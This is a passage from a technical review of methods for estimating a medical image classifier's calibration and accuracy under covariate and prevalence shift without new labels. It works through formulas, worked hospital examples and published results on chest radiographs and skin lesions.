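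*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that whoever deploys a model should first state which relation between source and target they assume. If they can't verify one, they need labelled target cases. Hospital records, such as the date of a new scanner or the start of an influenza outbreak, can provide some of the support for an assumption.

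### Reweighting the source errors under covariate shift

If the chance of disease given an image has not changed, the source diagnoses are still informative about every kind of image they cover. Only the mix of images is out of date, and weights can correct that. Let $p_s(x)$ and $p_t(x)$ be the densities of image $x$ in the source and target data, and let $\ell(x,y)$ be any quantity computed from an image and its diagnosis. Then

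$$E_t[\ell] = \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\,P(y \mid x)\,p_t(x)\,dx$$

$$= \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,p_s(x)\,dx = E_s[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

The first line uses the assumption by putting the source's $P(y \mid x)$ into an average over target images. The second line multiplies and divides by $p_s(x)$. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) derived this for the loss that temperature scaling and similar methods minimise. If $\ell$ is instead the classifier's confidence minus its correctness (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one), the weighted average is the confidence gap on the target data.

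Suppose 90% of a hospital's source images were sharp and 10% were blurred, and a worn scanner part has since raised the blurred share to 50%.

| Images | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Blurred | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.15 |

On the source data, the gap was $0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.024$. With the weights, it rises to 0.08, and the hospital needs no new diagnoses to calculate this.

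The cost is precision, since half of the total weight now rests on the few blurred source images. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 source images, the sum of the weights is 1,000 and the sum of their squares is about 2,778, so the weighted sample is about as precise as 360 equally weighted images. The real precision is somewhat worse, because the classifier's errors vary more on blurred images. If only 1% of the source images had been blurred, each blurred image would need a weight of 50, and the 1,000 images would be about as precise as 40 equally weighted ones.

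To estimate the ECE, the hospital also computes a weighted accuracy from the source images in each bin and compares it with the average confidence of the target images in the same bin. It can do the same for the disease probability, using the weighted share of diseased patients instead of accuracy.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved how far such a weighted disease frequency can be from the truth. Suppose the hospital knows the weights exactly and they all lie between $L$ and $U$. With $n$ labelled source images in $B$ bins of about equal size, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error in every bin is at most

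$$c\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)^2\sqrt{\frac{B\ln(6B/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant and $n$ is large enough. In the blur example $U/L$ is 9, so the bound is 81 times as wide as with no shift. This is far too pessimistic for that example, where an effective sample of 360 instead of 1,000 makes the standard error only about 1.7 times as large. Still, the bound shows that a few extreme weights can ruin an estimate even when the hospital knows them perfectly.

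Gupta and colleagues guarantee that the error still vanishes in the long run if the hospital has to estimate the weights, provided the estimates converge to the true weights. They don't give a rate at which the error vanishes. They call the problem "hopeless" when the weights are unknown and can behave arbitrarily badly.

### Images that the source data lack

Now suppose the source contained no blurred images. The weight for a blurred image would be 0.50 divided by zero, and there would be no source errors to multiply it by. A program that averaged over only the sharp images would report a gap of 0.01, although the true gap is still 0.08.

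If a fifth of the target images have no counterpart in the source data, the classifier's accuracy on them cannot be estimated by reweighting the source data. That accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall accuracy could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, however many images the hospital collects.

Partial overlap is riskier because the program returns a plausible number. If the source contains mildly blurred images and the target severely blurred ones, a crude measure of sharpness may put both in one group. The estimate then applies the calibration gap from the mildly blurred images to the severely blurred ones, for which it is probably too small.

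Even complete overlap doesn't help if, as with the sharpening filter described earlier, the same pattern now implies a different chance of disease.

### How anyone can weigh an image

Two kinds of image make the weights easy to count. Real images rarely repeat, and one with 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, so nobody can estimate its density directly. Pampari and Ermon therefore train a second classifier, a discriminator, to tell source images from target images. If $d(x)$ is the probability it gives to "target", Bayes' rule turns it into a weight:

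$$w(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t}\times\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target images used in training. With equal numbers, a probability of 0.90 gives a weight of 9, and 0.99 gives a weight of 99. A discriminator that is slightly overconfident can therefore multiply an image's influence by ten. So the method needs a second calibrated classifier to check the first. The hospital can at least check the calibration of the discriminator, because it knows where every image came from.

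The weights can also fail because the discriminator separates source from target too well. If a new scanner prints the date in a different corner, the discriminator may separate the two perfectly, making the weights useless even though the date doesn't affect the disease classifier. Pampari and Ermon reduce this problem by giving the discriminator a network's features instead of the pixels and, where possible, using features trained to be similar in source and target.

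But features that don't encode the date may not encode blur either, so covariate shift may hold for the pixels but not for the features. A blurred radiograph that has lost its pleural line can have much the same features as a sharp one without a line, so the discriminator would give both about the same weight even though their risk of disease differs.

Pampari and Ermon trained networks on pictures of everyday objects in one style, such as clip art, and tested them on another, such as photographs. In 12 such transfers, they compared weighted calibration with ordinary calibration on the source data. With Platt scaling, weighting lowered the ECE in 11 transfers and left it unchanged in the other. With temperature scaling, it lowered the ECE in six and raised it in six. Platt scaling fits more parameters, so it may have had more source-specific error for weighting to remove.

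Weighted calibration worked better when the weights were known, in a test on pairs of object classes mixed in new proportions. In two of the four pairs, ordinary temperature scaling left ECEs of 0.124 and 0.144. Weighting reduced both to 0.030, almost as low as calibrating with target labels. However, the test changed the class proportions, and the weights depended only on an image's class, so this was really a prevalence shift and avoided the hard part of covariate shift. With enough noise added to the weights, weighted calibration became worse than no calibration.

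None of these images were medical. The experiments also used target labels to measure the ECE of repaired probabilities, and did not test how well the method estimates the ECE of an unrepaired classifier. Repair and estimation use the same weights, so poor weights should harm both.

### Matching the risk at each score

Weighting tries to make the source images resemble the target images in every respect, but calibration needs less than that. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition. Under covariate shift, the frequency of disease at a score $s$ stays the same if and only if the average true risk of the images with that score stays the same:

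$$E_s\big[P(Y=1 \mid X)\,\big|\,S=s\big] = E_t\big[P(Y=1 \mid X)\,\big|\,S=s\big]$$

This follows almost directly from the rule for averaging probabilities, and it explains why some shifts are harmless. In the earlier example of standing and bedridden patients, a growing share of bedridden patients raised the average risk at a score of 0.30 to 36%. If the hospital had instead received twice as many of both groups, the mix of images would have changed without affecting calibration at 0.30.

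Nobody observes the true risk of an image, so Dong and colleagues estimate it. They attach an extra final layer to the network and train it on the labelled source images to give a probability $q(x)$. They then sort the images into bins by the classifier's score and compare the average $q$ of source and target images in each bin:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{m_j}{m}\,\big|\bar q_{s,j}-\bar q_{t,j}\big|$$

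Here $m_j$ of the $m$ target images fall in bin $j$. If the extra layer output the correct risks in the example, the bin at 0.30 would contribute 0.06 times its share of the target images. Retraining the network to make $L$ small should lead it to give standing and bedridden patients different scores.

Used as a monitor, $L$ would estimate how much calibration has changed since the source data only if the extra layer is accurate on target images. That layer learns from the same features and source diagnoses as the classifier. If it gives blurred images the same low risk as sharp images without a pleural line, the averages match and $L$ is zero, even though blur obscures a pneumothorax in some of them. Dong and colleagues show that estimating $L$ takes about as many images as estimating an ECE, but their bound has no term for the extra layer's errors.

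In their tests on pictures of digits, they trained on two collections and used the third, without its labels, as the target. The hardest target was a set of photographed house numbers. On it, the new loss reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of LeNet-5, a small network, from 61.9% to 21.5%. The best competing method without target labels reached 23.7%, while training with target labels gave 1.03%. Two larger networks still had ECEs of 36.8% and 38.4% after the new training. Despite the large improvement for LeNet-5, a probability that is off by more than 20 points on average would still be of little use to a clinician.

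The other tests used drawings, paintings and photographs of objects, with no medical images. The method also requires retraining, which a hospital that bought its classifier from a vendor usually can't do.

### Estimating calibration error under prevalence shift

Prevalence shift is easier to handle because it requires only one weight per diagnosis, rather than one per image. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses these weights to estimate calibration error directly. Diseased images and healthy images each look the same as before, and the classifier is unchanged, so each group must produce the same distribution of scores as before.

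The estimator first infers how common each diagnosis has become. Let $\omega_j$ be the target share of diagnosis $j$ divided by its source share. One of the available methods solves an equation for each predicted class $i$:

$$\sum_j P_s(\hat Y=i,\;Y=j)\;\omega_j = P_t(\hat Y=i)$$

The probabilities on the left come from the labelled source data, and the one on the right is a count of predictions on the target data. For the classifier with scores of 0.80 and 0.10, 32% of source patients scored high and were diseased, and 8% scored high and were healthy. The low scores split into 6% diseased and 54% healthy. Since 20% of target patients score high, the equations are

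$$0.32\,\omega_1 + 0.08\,\omega_0 = 0.20, \qquad 0.06\,\omega_1 + 0.54\,\omega_0 = 0.80$$

The solution is $\omega_1 = 0.262$ for disease and $\omega_0 = 1.45$ for healthy cases. Disease is about a quarter as common as before, which again gives a prevalence of 10%.

Next, the estimator works out how many patients at each score are diseased. If $n_{1b}$ of the $n$ source patients are diseased and fall in score bin $b$, and $m_b$ of the $m$ target patients fall in that bin, Bayes' rule gives

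$$\hat r_b = \frac{\omega_1\, n_{1b}/n}{m_b/m}$$

At 0.80 this is $0.262 \times 0.32/0.20 = 0.42$, and at 0.10 it is $0.262 \times 0.06/0.80 = 0.02$.

The last step averages the differences between these frequencies and the scores over the target patients, which gives $0.20 \times 0.38 + 0.80 \times 0.08 = 0.14$. Popordanoska and colleagues follow the same logic but normally average squared differences over 15 bins with equal numbers of cases. They also derive a variance for the estimate, so a hospital can see how much of it may be due to chance.

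If the same scores came from a new scanner, as at the other hospital in that example, the estimator would return the same disease frequencies, but they would be wrong.

If a classifier can give more than two different scores, a hospital can partly test the assumption that only the prevalence has changed. Suppose the classifier gives a middling score to 30% of diseased patients and 15% of healthy ones. Under the assumption, between 15% and 30% of all patients should get a middling score, whatever the new prevalence. If 45% of a large sample do, something else has changed. A share of 20% would not prove that only the prevalence had changed, because image blur can also produce that share.

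The classifier also has to separate diseased from healthy patients reasonably well. In the example, 84% of diseased patients and 13% of healthy ones score high, so an error of two percentage points in the share of high scores moves the estimated prevalence by about three points. If the figures were 40% and 30%, the same error would move it by 20 points. Every diagnosis in the target data must also occur in the source data (*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, 2020), because a new disease has no source cases to reweight.

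When these conditions hold, the estimated weights can be very accurate. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) simulated two classes whose proportions changed from 50% each to 20% and 80%. A classifier that was perfectly calibrated before the change was miscalibrated afterwards, and the estimated weights corrected it almost as well as the true weights did.

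### How well the prevalence estimator works

The test on medical images used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides in which the classifier looks for tumours. Popordanoska and colleagues kept five healthy images for every tumour image in the source data, and varied the ratio in the target data from 5:1 to 1:4. The estimated calibration error stayed close to the error computed with labels throughout, though the estimate's variance grew as the target ratio moved further from the source ratio.

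Estimates were worst with the smallest samples (1,000 source and 1,000 target images). They also worsened when tumours were very rare in the source data (160 tumour images and 16,000 healthy ones). More target images can't solve that problem, because the method uses only the source data to estimate how tumours are scored.

This is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumption is true. Popordanoska and colleagues ensured that it was true by taking source and target images from the same original training collection and discarding some images of one class. A hospital can't control how its patients change, and their tumours may become smaller as well as rarer. The Camelyon17 test doesn't measure how far off the estimate would be in that case.

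The estimates for wildlife photographs suggest another reason for caution in monitoring. The table gives calibration errors multiplied by 100, the scale that Popordanoska and colleagues use.

| Network | Source error | True target error | Estimated target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| ViT-Large, larger images | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
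| Swin-Large | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

Monitoring depends on detecting the rise in calibration error, which the estimator exaggerated for all four networks, even though its estimates look close to the true errors. For ViT-Large, the true error rose by 0.33 and the estimated error by 0.63. On product reviews, the estimated rise was within about 20% of the true rise for each of four language models, and was usually too low.

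*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, uses the estimator to recalibrate a classifier. It tries different temperatures on the unlabelled target data and keeps the one with the lowest estimated calibration error. Averaged over several networks, this matched or beat the alternatives, including methods built for covariate shift. But no temperature can correct a pure prevalence shift, and the estimated class shares are already enough to apply the odds correction. *LaSCal* is therefore most useful for a classifier that was also overconfident before the shift.

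### Choosing an assumption

A hospital that doesn't know which shift it has can calculate the error under both assumptions. Two small results would be mildly reassuring, but the actual error could still be large. In the two-score example, accuracy is 0.88 under covariate shift and 0.87 under prevalence shift, but 0.74 at the hospital with the new scanner.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | What it can estimate | How the assumption breaks | Tested on medical images? |
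|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio weighting (Pampari and Ermon; Gupta and colleagues) | The chance of disease given an image is unchanged, and the source contains every kind of target image | Labelled source images, unlabelled target images, a discriminator | Confidence gap, ECE, disease frequency at each score | The target contains a severity of blur missing from the source, or a new filter changes what a pattern means | No |
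| Class weighting (Popordanoska and colleagues) | Diseased and healthy images look the same as before, and only their shares change | Labelled source predictions, unlabelled target predictions | Prevalence, calibration error of the disease probability | A new scanner changes the scores, or the disease is at an earlier stage | Yes, on lymph node slides with artificially altered prevalence |
| Expectation consistency (Dong and colleagues) | The chance of disease given an image is unchanged, and the extra layer estimates it correctly on target images | Labelled source images, unlabelled target images, the ability to retrain the network | Change in disease frequency at each score | The extra layer makes the same mistake as the classifier | No |

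## Can the classifier's own confidence reveal that its calibration has changed?

The classifier's confidence can reveal a change in calibration only in part. A hospital can compute the classifier's mean confidence on unlabelled images, so any method that estimates accuracy from the confidences also gives an estimate of the confidence gap, which is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Of the three methods in common use, average confidence and difference of confidences assume a value for the gap in advance, so they cannot detect a change in it. Average thresholded confidence can return a new gap, but it estimates the gap from the distribution of the confidence scores, which may have little to do with how many predictions are correct.

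### Three estimates of accuracy

Let $a_s$ and $\bar c_s$ be the classifier's accuracy and mean confidence on labelled validation images from the source data, and let $\bar c_t$ be its mean confidence on the target images.

Average confidence estimates accuracy on the target data as the mean confidence, $\hat a = \bar c_t$. Researchers also call it confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), particularly when they extend it to measures other than accuracy. The implied gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore $\bar c_t - \bar c_t = 0$ for any set of images.

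Difference of confidences (DoC) comes from *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), which found average confidence unreliable as an estimate of accuracy but its change informative. The simple version lowers the validation accuracy by the fall in confidence:

$$\hat a = a_s - (\bar c_s - \bar c_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar c_t - \hat a = \bar c_s - a_s$$

The implied gap is always the one the developers measured on the validation images.

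Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which chooses a threshold $\theta$ so that the share of validation images with confidence above $\theta$ equals the validation accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target images with confidence above the same $\theta$.

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 and a mean confidence of 0.92 on validation images. On the target images, its mean confidence is 0.85, and 78% of the images score above the threshold. Its true accuracy on these images, which the hospital doesn't know, is 0.70.

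| Method | Estimated accuracy | Implied confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.15 |

All three estimates are below 0.90, so a hospital could use any of them to detect the fall in accuracy. But average confidence and DoC would not reveal the change in calibration, and the threshold method would reveal about half of the true gap.

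There is a fuller version of DoC. As Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, the original method corrupts source images in several ways and fits a regression that predicts accuracy from the fall in confidence. If accuracy falls by $\beta$ for each unit of lost confidence, the implied gap becomes

$$(\bar c_s - a_s) + (\beta - 1)(\bar c_s - \bar c_t)$$

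With $\beta = 2$, the estimate in the example is 0.76 and the gap is 0.09. Matching the true accuracy would take a $\beta$ of nearly 2.9, but the right value can't be determined from the target images. If a corruption lowers accuracy without lowering confidence, no value of $\beta$ corrects the estimate.

### What the threshold adds

The gap that the threshold method returns can change because two sets of images can have the same mean confidence but different shares of images with confidence above $\theta$. Here are three invented sets of 100 images, with $\theta = 0.75$.

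| Images | Confidences | Mean confidence | Share above 0.75 | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 90 at 0.96, 10 at 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Target | 78 at 0.94, 22 at 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Another target | 100 at 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | −0.15 |

For the last set, the method would estimate the accuracy at 100% and indicate that the classifier is badly underconfident, but a confidence of 0.85 doesn't justify either conclusion.

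Garg and colleagues explain the threshold as a rule that counts a prediction as correct if its confidence is above $\theta$ and wrong if it is below. Many predictions are counted wrongly, but on the source data the two kinds of mistake cancel. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5 of the 90 validation images above the threshold and right on 5 of the 10 below it. The number of correct predictions is then $90 - 5 + 5 = 90$, the same as the number above the threshold. If the classifier is wrong on 14 of the 78 target images above the threshold and right on 6 of the 22 below it, the number of correct predictions is $78 - 14 + 6 = 70$. The estimate is 8 points too high because confident errors have become more common, which is the change a calibration monitor is meant to detect.

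The threshold method can also imply a gap where there is none. If a classifier stays perfectly calibrated while a tenth of its images move from a confidence of 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy and mean confidence both fall by 0.035, and the true gap stays at zero. But the method counts each image that falls below the threshold as an error, so its accuracy estimate falls by 0.10 and the implied gap rises by 0.065.

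Kivimäki and colleagues saw this bias in a simulation where each prediction's confidence score was its probability of being correct, so the scores were calibrated by construction. As a shift lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%, average confidence still matched accuracy on average, but the threshold method underestimated accuracy by a growing amount. Based on the score distributions they give, the threshold was about 0.80 and the method's final estimate was about 81%. A hospital using the method to monitor calibration would have seen about three points of overconfidence that did not exist, so an implied gap of that size is no reason for alarm.

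### The error of the estimate is the miscalibration

Kivimäki and colleagues give a good theoretical justification for using average confidence to estimate accuracy. If the classifier is calibrated on the target images, a share $s$ of its predictions with confidence $s$ are correct. Averaged over all the images, accuracy therefore equals mean confidence, so the estimate is unbiased and converges to the true accuracy as the number of images grows.

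The condition is the very thing the hospital wants to check. Write $g_s$ and $g_t$ for the confidence gap on the source and target data. The absolute errors of the two simpler methods are

$$|\bar c_t - a_t| = |g_t| \quad\text{for average confidence}, \qquad |g_t - g_s| \quad\text{for DoC}$$

Average confidence, used as an estimate of accuracy, is wrong by exactly the confidence gap, which is the difference between average confidence and true accuracy. The difference of confidences (DoC) method is wrong by exactly the change in that gap between the original and new data. Neither method can detect the source of its own error. When researchers publish these errors for labelled test sets, they are therefore publishing measurements of calibration.

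DoC is therefore more accurate than average confidence whenever the gap keeps its sign and ends up more than half as large as before. Kivimäki and colleagues state the narrower condition that the gap has to grow. But if it shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03, average confidence is off by 0.03 and DoC by only 0.01.

In their main experiments, Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on simulated data with two measurements per case. They then raised the share of hard cases without changing the chance of each outcome given the measurements. They estimated accuracy in batches of 500 cases, which is closer to a hospital's monthly caseload than the many thousands of images in most earlier tests.

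The results varied widely between classifiers. When the true boundary between the classes was a curve, the accuracy of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, fell from 92.2% to 86.9%, and average confidence estimated that accuracy with an error of about one point throughout. The accuracy of logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, about the same as tossing a coin. After recalibration on source data, its calibration error was 0.1% before the shift and 27.2% after it. The error of average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy rose from 1.4 to 26.8 points, so average confidence reflected almost none of the drop.

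When the scores had first been recalibrated on source data, the error of average confidence as an estimate of accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the expected calibration error (ECE) across all classifiers and degrees of shift. Most of this correlation follows from the definitions, although Kivimäki and colleagues present it as one of their most interesting findings. The error is the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, which can't exceed the ECE. For the threshold method the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.61, so its errors also have other causes.

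They also derive a confidence interval for average confidence. It treats each prediction as a coin that lands on "right" with probability $s_i$, which gives a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)}$$

For 500 images with the target confidences in the table above, the standard error is 0.014, and the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 0.82 to 0.88. The true accuracy of 0.70 is far below this range. The interval allows for chance but assumes that the classifier is calibrated, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the classifier is working.

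### Chest radiographs from three collections

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test on medical images, in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They trained separate classifiers for fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart and pneumothorax on each of three public collections of chest radiographs: CheXpertPlus (223,228 images), PadChest (160,861) and ChestX-ray8 (112,120). They then tested each of the nine classifiers on held-out images from its own collection and on the other two collections.

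Accuracy tells a clinician little about a rare disease, so they extended DoC and the threshold method to the full confusion matrix, the counts of true and false positives and negatives. The extension treats flagged and unflagged patients separately. For the threshold method, one threshold $\theta^+$ makes the share of flagged validation images above it equal the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. A second threshold $\theta^-$ does the same for the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who are healthy. Applying the thresholds to the target images gives estimates of both values. With $n^+$ flagged and $n^-$ unflagged patients,

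$$\widehat{TP} = n^+\,\widehat{PPV}, \qquad \widehat{FN} = n^-\,(1-\widehat{NPV}), \qquad \widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\widehat{TP}}{\widehat{TP}+\widehat{FN}}$$

where recall is the share of diseased patients that the classifier flags. The class-specific version of DoC adjusts the validation PPV and NPV by the change in mean confidence within each group. Flühmann and colleagues compared these with average confidence and with naive versions that simply put the measure of interest in the place of accuracy.

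The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate.

| Method | Accuracy, own collection | Accuracy, other collections | PPV, other collections | Recall, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.476 | 0.124 |
| ATC | 0.003 | 0.064 | 0.236 | 0.160 |
| Class-specific ATC | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.148 | 0.105 |
| DoC | 0.003 | 0.068 | 0.192 | 0.146 |
| Class-specific DoC | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.155 | 0.188 |

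On average, the five methods' accuracy estimates were off by about 0.007 on a classifier's own collection and 0.05 on the others. Flühmann and colleagues call the class-specific estimates reliable under real shifts, but this is too favourable, because even the best of them were off by 10 points for recall and 15 for PPV. The class-specific version of DoC estimated recall less accurately than plain average confidence.

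The error of DoC equals the change in the overall confidence gap, so that gap changed by about 0.068 on average between collections. Class-specific ATC had an error of 0.028, less than half as large. Among flagged patients, the gap between mean disease probability and actual frequency changed by 0.155, and the class-specific ATC estimate was off by 0.148, hardly better than assuming no change. The method therefore worked for the overall gap, which depends mostly on the many unflagged patients, but largely failed for the flagged patients, whom a doctor is most likely to act on.

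By the same reasoning, the error of average confidence for PPV is the difference between the mean predicted probability of disease among flagged patients and the share of them who were diseased. This difference was 0.476 on the other collections, but it was already 0.471 on the classifiers' own collections, where the overall gap was only 0.024. So these classifiers were badly calibrated for flagged patients before any shift took place.

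Recalibration did not fix the estimates based on average confidence. Ordinary temperature scaling left the calibration error nearly unchanged. Using a separate temperature for each predicted class reduced it substantially, but the estimates of accuracy, PPV and the other measures did not consistently improve. This seems to contradict the close correlation in the simulations of Kivimäki and colleagues. Errors in opposite directions may have been cancelling out before recalibration, in which case better calibration within bins would not always reduce the overall gap.

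### An artefact and a change in prevalence

Flühmann and colleagues also made two artificial shifts, both for pleural effusion in CheXpertPlus. In one, they added white vertical bars to the sides of some radiographs. In 80% of the training and validation images, the bars were present with disease or absent without it, and the classifier learned to rely on them. Across the test sets, they varied the share of images that followed this pattern from 0% to 100%.

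As more images broke the pattern, real performance fell. The estimates also fell, but by too little. When more images followed the pattern than in validation, the estimates were too low. The threshold methods did best. A hypothetical example shows why both errors occur. Suppose accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.92 on images that follow the pattern, while on images that break it accuracy is 0.50 and mean confidence is 0.75. If the share of images that break the pattern rises from 20% to 80%, accuracy falls by 0.25 but mean confidence falls by only 0.10, so DoC overestimates accuracy. If the share instead drops to zero, accuracy rises more than mean confidence, so DoC underestimates accuracy.

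This experiment favoured the methods because the classifier was less confident on images where the bars contradicted the anatomy. When blur hides a pneumothorax, confidence can rise instead, which would move the estimates in the wrong direction.

For the other shift, they resampled the test images so that between 5% and 95% of patients had an effusion, instead of the original 38%. Every method did badly. Average confidence was accurate only at prevalences where the calibration error happened to be low. The naive versions of DoC and ATC were good at estimating measures that don't depend on prevalence, such as recall, but bad at estimating PPV. The class-specific versions tracked PPV better, but still with large errors, and their estimates of recall wrongly changed too.

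The earlier classifier with two scores, 0.80 and 0.10, illustrates the problem. The share of patients who score 0.80 falls from 40% to 20% at two hospitals, at one because the disease has become rarer and at the other because a new scanner blurs the images. Confidence within each predicted class does not change, so class-specific DoC still estimates a PPV of 0.80 and an NPV of 0.90 at both hospitals.

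| Measure | Estimate at both hospitals | Truth, rarer disease | Truth, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| NPV | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Recall was 0.84 before either change. It stays at 0.84 when the disease becomes rarer, but the estimate drops to 0.67 because the formula combines the new number of flagged patients with the old predictive values. At the hospital with the new scanner, the recall estimate is much too high. Where the disease became rarer, the accuracy estimate is almost right, but only because the errors in PPV and NPV cancel.

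### Skin lesions from seven other sources

Results on skin images are more encouraging. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of images to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion, then estimated its accuracy on seven collections from other institutions. Average confidence was off by 20.8 percentage points, DoC by 15.3 and ATC by 8.3. Using separate thresholds for each predicted class reduced ATC's error to 6.0 points, and an ensemble that averages three calibrated estimates was off by 3.9.

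The first two numbers mean that the confidence gap averaged about 21 points on the outside collections and had moved by about 15 points from its validation value. ATC would have revealed much of this. Its average error was 8.3 points, so the gap it implied must have averaged at least 12.5 points in size, which is enough to notice. The ensemble would have come closer still, but Li and colleagues used a different combination of estimates for each task and measure. If they chose the combinations using test results, the ensemble's reported error is too optimistic.

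The threshold worked better here than for the flagged patients in the chest radiographs, evidently because the skin classifier's confidence fell enough on unfamiliar images for many of them to cross it. This may not happen elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe the transfer of the fitted values to new data as an assumption, and they say the best results require labels to keep their meaning and the patient population to stay the same. Under severe shifts, they recommend checking a small labelled sample.

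### Recalibrating for the new mix of images

Average confidence would work if someone could recalibrate the scores for the target images. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to do this for two-class problems with density-ratio weighting, which gives source cases that resemble the target data more influence. They fit a function $q$ that turns the classifier's disease score into a recalibrated probability, using the weighted source diagnoses. Then they apply $q$ to the target scores and average:

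$$\hat a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\begin{cases} q(p_i) & \text{if the classifier predicts disease}\\ 1-q(p_i) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The classifier's probabilities and predictions stay unchanged, so its mean confidence minus $\hat a$ can differ both from zero and from the validation gap. In the earlier example, where the share of blurred images rose from 10% to 50%, correct weights would give the true gap of 0.08. The extra information comes from the images, through the weights.

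Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated accuracy is at most the calibration error of the recalibrated probabilities on the target data. This bound is small only if the recalibration worked, and checking that would require diagnoses for the target data.

They tested the method on United States census records, using 959 dataset-classifier combinations and batches of 2,000 people. To make errors comparable across tasks, they divided each one by the amount that accuracy normally varies between batches of that size. If accuracy varies only by chance, assuming it has stayed at its old value gives an average error of about 0.8 on this scale.

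| Method | Average error for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assume the old accuracy | 1.62 |
| ATC | 1.58 |
| DoC (regression version) | 1.13 |
| Average confidence, recalibrated on source data | 1.08 |
| Weighted source accuracy | 1.04 |
| Weighted recalibration | 0.97 |

The gain over ordinary recalibration is small on average but larger on a measure that penalises big errors more heavily (1.28 against 1.75), so the weighting helps mainly where ordinary recalibration makes large errors. ATC had about half the error of DoC on the skin images but was barely better here than assuming no change, which suggests that its success depends on the task.

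Białek and colleagues say that their method works best on data with few dimensions, and they did not test it on images. A census record has a handful of entries, while even a radiograph shrunk to fit a network's input has tens of thousands of pixels. The method also requires that the chance of disease given an image is unchanged and that the source data cover every kind of target image. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most label-free estimators make such strong assumptions about where the change comes from, while changes in the population and faults in the data can occur together. For example, a hospital might open a new ward and replace a detector in the same month.

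### What a plot of the scores can still show

A hospital can plot the mean confidence, the entropy or a histogram of scores over time without estimating accuracy. This is a quick and easy way to see that the outputs have changed. With the target confidences in the threshold example, the mean over 100 images has a standard error of about 0.017, so a fall from 0.92 to 0.85 would be noticeable within days.

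Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. For a yes-or-no finding, it depends only on the confidence, so a threshold on entropy sorts the images exactly as a threshold on confidence does. The mean entropy can still differ between sets with the same mean confidence. In the threshold example, both target sets have a mean confidence of 0.85, but their mean entropies are 0.33 and 0.42. With more than two classes, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. On the seven kinds of skin lesion, using entropy instead of confidence reduced the error of ATC from 8.3 to 7.4 points. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* reports that the change in average entropy did better than other baselines on natural shifts, but was less accurate than the change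 in confidence.

The histogram contains more information than either average, and a histogram of the logits can sometimes hint at the cause. If only the prevalence changes, the logits of diseased and healthy patients keep their own distributions but mix in different proportions. If new software lowers every logit by 1, the whole histogram moves left and keeps its shape. With many images, these two patterns look different. A partial blur is harder to recognise because it can produce nearly the same histogram as a fall in prevalence.

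The histogram can change even when calibration does not. In the simulation with calibrated scores, accuracy fell by six points and the histogram changed visibly, yet confidence still matched accuracy at every level. Calibration can also worsen without changing the histogram, because accuracy can fall while confidence stays the same.

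## Can a second model show when the first is wrongly confident?

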